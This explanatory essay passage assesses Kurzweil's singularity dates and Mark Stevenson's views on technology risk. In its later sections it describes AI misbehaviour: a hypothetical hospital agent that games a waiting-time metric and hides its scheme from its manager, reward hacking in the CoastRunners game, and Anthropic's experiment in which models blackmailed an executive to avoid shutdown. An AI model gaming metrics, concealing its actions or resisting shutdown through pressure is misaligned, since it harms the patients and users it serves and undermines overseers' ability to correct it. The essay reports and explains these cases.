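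The evidence for 2045 is thinner. AI now helps to build AI, which supports the third step. According to The Rundown AI, the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI researchers who were asked about specific ideas behind a recent model, GPT-6 Astra, credited those ideas to people, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

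A near doubling of the pace is a large effect, but the singularity requires the pace to keep rising as each generation of AI builds the next. A single measurement can't show whether that will happen or whether the gains will start large and then shrink, as in Naam's case.

Kurzweil's billionfold figure would require nearly $200 trillion worth of computers in 2045 to match a billion times the brainpower of everyone alive in 2005. That is far more than the world now produces in a year. This calculation assumes that "more powerful" means more calculations per second, that one brain and a $1,000 computer in 2020 each perform 10^16 of them, as he estimates, and that computing per dollar then doubles every year. Kurzweil can avoid this problem only if the doubling time keeps shrinking, but it has grown since he wrote.

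Merging with machines depends on different technology. Surgeons have given a few paralysed people implants that let them control a computer by thought, but Kurzweil expects billions of robots to travel through the brain's capillaries, and nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s. Progress in language models is little evidence about either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, a response to Kurzweil's 2005 book, allowed that people might have superintelligent AI, nanobots and uploaded brains in a century. He thought this less likely than enthusiasts supposed, and did not consider it a reason to neglect war, poverty or disease.

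### Scoring Kurzweil's earlier predictions

Kurzweil often supports his long-range dates by pointing to his past predictions. In the Q&A for his 2005 book, he said he had been making accurate predictions for over twenty years. The science journalist John Rennie examined that record for IEEE Spectrum shortly before Stevenson's book came out and found it surprisingly hard to score.

One of his examples is a talk from February 2005, in which Kurzweil said that "by 2010 computers will disappear" because they would be small enough to fit into clothing and the surroundings. Taken literally, this was wrong. A more generous reading is that phones and other small devices would take over many of a computer's jobs, which is true. But Rennie pointed out that smartphones were already on sale in 2005, and some of the audience probably had one in their pocket, so this reading makes the prediction trivial.

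Kurzweil did better on telephone translation. In 1999 he predicted that by 2009 people who spoke different languages would commonly use software to talk to each other by phone. He defended this by citing smartphone apps that emerged at the end of 2009, though he admitted that one could quibble about how common their use was. He had the right idea, but his date was several years too early. He was also too early in predicting self-driving cars for 2009, though they now carry paying passengers in several cities.

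Kurzweil scored himself much higher, at 94.4 per cent. Of his 108 predictions for 2009, he counted 89 as entirely correct and another 13 as "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. He was replying to the blogger Michael Anissimov, who had listed seven predictions that looked wrong, and he fairly objected that these seven were a biased sample. But his own tally has a worse problem, because he decided afterwards what each prediction had meant. The bet with Kapor avoids this by fixing the rules in advance.

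Kurzweil's record is good evidence that he notices important technologies early. It is weaker evidence for the particular years he predicts, because predictions counted as "essentially correct" may have come true a few years late. A delay of that length would lose him the bet, though it matters little for a translation app.

### Stevenson on the dates, merging and long life

The reviews and interviews do not report what Stevenson thought of either the 2029 or the 2045 forecast. Walker comes closest, stating at CleanTechies that the book gives reasons why people will probably remain the most intelligent machines on the planet. If Stevenson meant this to hold for the next few decades, it contradicts the 2045 forecast. It conflicts less with the 2029 forecast, because a machine could match people without surpassing them. His view was reasonable in 2011 but is harder to defend now that AI can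 do original mathematics.

Stevenson's remarks about the unpredictability of exponential change suggest another difference from Kurzweil. Kurzweil compares the singularity to a black hole's event horizon, which is hard to see past, but he dates it to 2045 and feels able to describe most of what happens before then. Someone who finds fast-growing technologies as hard to predict as Stevenson does has little reason to accept a precise date, though Stevenson may not have drawn that conclusion himself.

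There is even less evidence of Stevenson's view on merging with machines. Lewis's line about humans becoming a new species describes Kurzweil's opinion, not Stevenson's. The passage Ridley quotes, about people evolving through culture and technology, is broad enough to cover reading glasses as well as nanobots in the brain.

Stevenson's views on long life are better documented, and Walker reports that he doubts extreme longevity. That doubt need not extend to the AI dates. Kurzweil connects the two subjects because he expects nanobots to repair the body as well as extend the mind, but longer lives depend on medical advances that human-level AI doesn't require. Walker's own objection to thousand-year lifespans was that each generation should make room for the next. Stevenson raised a similar worry with Bookbag about what would be good for humankind, which someone could share while still expecting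 Kurzweil to win his bet.

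## What Stevenson says and leaves out about the risks of superhuman AI

Stevenson expects some of the technologies in his book to kill people. He told Forces of Geek that nearly everything he encountered had downsides, and he had no doubt there would be "a biotech Three Mile Island and a nanotech 9/11". He also thought the new tools would very likely save many more people than they killed.

His two comparisons describe different dangers. The 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania was an accident that began with a mechanical fault, which the operators misread and made worse, while 9/11 was a deliberate attack. The book seems to cover both kinds of disaster, since the Chemistry World reviewer mentions a warning that the next Chernobyl or 9/11 is never far off. In a review at CleanTechies, Walker sums up the biotechnology chapters as "Give us the medicine.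 Save us from the weapons."

According to a reader who reviewed the book on Goodreads in 2020, Stevenson finds that each earlier technology he examines brought a catastrophe, or the possibility of one, and that people came through it with new laws and tighter regulation. By the same account, he expects a similar response to future disasters. One reader's summary is weak evidence of a book's argument, but this one fits Three Mile Island, after which American regulators tightened their rules.

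Stevenson was less confident about governments in a March 2011 radio interview, Marketplace's *Looking at the future optimistically*. He said that the way government operates had hardly changed in 300 years, and that the resulting gap between legislation and technology "can be dangerous". So he seems to have counted on governments to learn from disasters while doubting that they could keep up with technology. Learning from disasters may be good enough if each one is limited and leaves time to change the rules before the next.

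### Accident, misuse and misalignment

When asked about smartphones and Twitter, Stevenson also told Forces of Geek that "technology is a dumb tool, it's how you use it that matters". It would be unfair to treat this remark as his theory of AI, but many people think of AI this way, and the view describes some dangers well and others badly.

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its makers or users did not intend, and it differs from accidents and misuse. If a hospital asks an AI agent to shorten waits in its emergency department, a software fault that wipes some patients' records would be an accident, and a manager ordering the agent to falsify the waiting times would be misuse. Misalignment can happen even when the software works and the manager is honest.

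Say the developers trained the agent to lower the average wait in the hospital's records, where the clock starts when a patient registers. Adding nurses on busy evenings would cut that average to 90 minutes. Registering patients an hour after they arrive would cut the recorded average to 60 minutes, although everyone would still wait two hours. The agent chooses late registration because it gives the lower recorded average.

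If the agent can also predict that the manager will cancel this scheme on discovering it, a plan that keeps the manager from finding out will lower the average for longer. To choose that plan, the agent only needs to be good at predicting what people will do, not to have malice or fear being switched off.

A careful, well-meaning user can prevent most of the harm from a dumb tool. The hospital manager meant well, but being careful would have helped only if it included checking how the agent got its results. Greater ability can make the problem worse, because a more capable agent will find more ways to lower the number and hide them better.

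The person who chose a bad target and let the agent change the registration desk without approval bears responsibility, so someone could still call this an accident. Unlike a damaged reactor, though, an AI agent can make plans to get around the people trying to repair it. Developers also can't usually find a wrong aim by reading the program, because they train modern AI instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview with the AI risk researcher Nate Soares, discusses this contrast between systems that people "grow" and systems that they "craft", and whether superhuman AI is fundamentally different from earlier threats such as nuclear weapons.

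### What was in print by 2011

The worry about losing control of superhuman AI was more than forty years old when Stevenson began his research. The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1965. He is best known for the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that people often leave out when they quote him.

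Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the subject to a wide audience in 2000 with his Wired article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He traced his alarm to a conversation with Kurzweil two years earlier. Joy wanted researchers to give up some lines of work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) lists "badly programmed superintelligence" among the possible causes of human extinction. In his example, people ask an AI to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The example is far-fetched, but it has the same fault as the hospital case, in that the agent takes the request literally and ignores everything else people care about.

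Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on AI risk at a small American institute, gave the fullest account of misalignment then available in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He retold a possibly apocryphal story about army researchers who trained a neural network to recognise camouflaged tanks. The network did well on their photographs but failed elsewhere. They had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so it had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky feared that an AI could similarly behave well only while it was weak, and that by the time it behaved badly it might be too powerful for anyone to correct.

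If he was right, the pattern of disaster followed by regulation fails, because it relies on survivors. Stevenson's comparison of lives saved and lives lost also fails unless it includes a small chance of a very large loss. At the population of 2011, a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone means an average of 70 million deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. But nobody in 2011 had a sound way to estimate that chance, and multiplying a guess by seven billion can easily produce an alarming total.

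### Whether Stevenson came across the argument

Stevenson went to the right place to hear about the risks of superhuman AI, because the Future of Humanity Institute studied AI as a possible cause of human extinction. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2007) complained that people often treat humanity's future as a topic for idle speculation, even though their assumptions about it shape private and public decisions. Stevenson would have agreed, since he feared that fatalism could bring about a bad future.

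But Stevenson went there to discuss transhumanism. Profile Books says he went to meet transhumanists who "intend to live forever". Doctorow names Bostrom among the people in the book, so Bostrom is a likely host, but neither Doctorow nor Forces of Geek reports what anyone at the institute said. AI could easily have come up. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) traces the idea of an AI-driven singularity back to Good, so anyone reading up on transhumanism might have come across the idea in that paper.

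The opening chapter is called "The world's most dangerous idea", according to the Wellcome Collection's catalogue. The phrase refers to transhumanism rather than extinction. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama used it because he worried that enhanced people would undermine equal rights.

Reviewers give a friendlier picture of the AI chapters. The Earthbound Report says that Stevenson met the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal to discuss AI, and his publisher mentions a robot in Boston with mood swings. A Goodreads reader was impressed by an AI that could derive scientific laws from raw data, probably Eureqa, a program from Cornell, which Stevenson visited. If Stevenson believed his own reasons for expecting people to stay ahead of machines, he had little cause to worry about superhuman AI.

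The available interviews and reviews do not show Stevenson discussing misalignment. According to the summary in Technology Liberation Front's *Mark Stevenson on his tour of the future* (2011), a March 2011 podcast covered nanotechnology, transhumanism, communications and space. The book may still cover the subject. The Earthbound Report's reviewer told a commenter that poverty and biodiversity got only single sentences, then added, "Actually, I'm not being very fair there", because Stevenson had worked them in alongside other topics. Reviewers could have missed a few paragraphs on AI risk in the same way.

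Stevenson had good reasons to put climate and biotechnology first, even if the book does leave out the risk from superhuman AI. Climate change was already doing measurable damage, and he could describe possible remedies in some detail. He told Marketplace that Klaus Lackner needed $20 million to turn his carbon-scrubbing prototype into a product, that 100 million of the machines would solve the problem, and that the world already made 73 million cars a year. In biotechnology, the geneticist Craig Venter's team had put a synthetic genome into a living bacterium in 2010. Stevenson's two conversations with AIs, however, had been terrible. Few people feared AI, and most of their arguments were about machines that nobody knew how to build.

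Stevenson's own standards give a reason to criticize his treatment of misalignment. In a statement that The Marginalian quotes, he said that people should be "fully informed about all the options we face". In his climate chapters, he also accepted that an uncertain danger can deserve attention. Walker reports that Stevenson argued the climate scientists' picture may be incomplete without being wrong, and that he wasn't happy to bet against them. Someone could say the same about Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The comparison is limited, because climate scientists had decades of measurements and broad agreement. It would justify a few pages on misalignment in a book with a chapter on spaceflight, but not a whole section like the one on climate.

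### Kurzweil on peril

Stevenson could also have heard about these dangers from Kurzweil. *The Singularity Is Near* has a long chapter on the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, in which Kurzweil discusses Yudkowsky's work and concedes that there will be "no absolute protection against strong AI". He opposes Joy's proposal to abandon whole fields because he thinks doing so would drive research underground. He prefers an open market in which many groups develop AI gradually and customers reject what they don't like. He also expects people to merge with AI, so that "it will reflect our values because it will be us".

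The merging argument has a timing problem. Even in Kurzweil's own forecast, human-level machines arrive before the nanobots that connect people to them, and language models have so far advanced much faster than nanobots. People may have to live with very capable AI for a long time before they can merge with it, if they ever can. The market argument works better for faults that customers notice. In the hospital example, a customer who saw only the recorded waiting times would have been delighted and noticed no fault.

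According to the magazine profile *I, Robot*, some of Kurzweil's fellow futurists feared that superhuman computers would treat people as pets or food, but he insisted that the machines would love and honour us as their ancestors. He may be right, but people would have to build machines that felt that way, and nobody knew how.

Kurzweil made nearly the same argument as Stevenson about lives saved and lost in a 2004 interview for the American Foundation for the Blind, *An Oral History Interview with Ray Kurzweil, Part 3 of 4*. He blamed technology for amplifying the destruction of two world wars, which he said had killed a hundred million people, but he still thought that people had "benefited a lot more than we've been hurt". Both versions of the argument work for the past but are little help in judging a danger that has no precedent.

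Kurzweil's position had changed little twenty years later. In *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds*, a Spectator review of *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Honigmann (2024) reports that Kurzweil lists the dangers of nuclear war, new biochemical threats, runaway nanotechnology and rogue AI, but calls himself "cautiously optimistic". He thinks AI will make such problems easier to solve, and he wants its powers distributed equally so that its effects reflect the values of humanity as a whole.

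Honigmann calls him "a master of all sciences except politics" and doubts that wealthy elites will share as readily as he expects. Spreading AI widely would stop one group from dominating everyone else, but it would also let more people misuse it, and it wouldn't correct a wrong goal that every copy of a system had learned.

### Stevenson on AI since 2011

Stevenson's later work has mostly been about climate. His current profile at Profile Books describes him as co-founder of a carbon removal company and a former adviser to the UK Ministry of Defence on peace, national security and climate change. It lists some of his questions about the future: climate change, inequality, the retreat of democracy and the failure of markets to price risk properly, "to name just four". AI isn't on the list, although the failure to price risk could cover it, since a company that releases a dangerous system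 may not pay for the harm.

Stevenson has discussed AI in public at least twice. He presents a comedy podcast with Jon Richardson and the futurist Ed Gillespie, and Keep It Light Media's *It's A.I. Wonderful Life* (2022) gives "the landscape and future of A.I." as a topic for their Christmas episode. The 39-minute episode came out about three weeks after ChatGPT and also covered nuclear fusion, the year ahead and whether tea is overrated. Keep It Light Media's *Jon Richardson and the Futurenauts* lists 26 episodes from November 2022 to November 2025, and only this one has AI in its title. However, titles are a poor guide to what a rambling comedy show discusses, and the podcast published nothing between March 2024 and November 2025, when AI was advancing quickly.

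The other occasion was a festival event on what its organisers called "the looming AI apocalypse". Hay Festival's *Timandra Harkness and Mark Stevenson talk to Martin Wright* is undated, but it describes Harkness's *Technology is not the Problem*, published in 2024, as her latest book, which suggests the event took place in 2024 or later. The organisers offered a choice between an apocalypse "beyond all human control" and a new golden age. They did not report which Stevenson expected or whether he rejected the choice, though his preference for "could" over "will" would suggest that he did. There is no good evidence on whether he has changed his mind about machines overtaking people.

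### Unintended conduct since 2011

Misalignment was largely theoretical when Stevenson wrote, but researchers have since observed it in working systems. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), OpenAI described an AI it had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the AI circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets repeatedly while crashing and catching fire. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average without finishing the course.

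Language models have done more worrying things in experiments. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 leading models access to email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and many models threatened to expose the affair. The dumb tool view does not easily explain this result, because no user had asked for blackmail and some models acknowledged in their reasoning that it was unethical.

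Neither result shows that AI could cause human extinction. The boat existed only in a game, and Anthropic's researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down. Extinction would require far more capable systems with persistent harmful aims that people failed to detect or stop.
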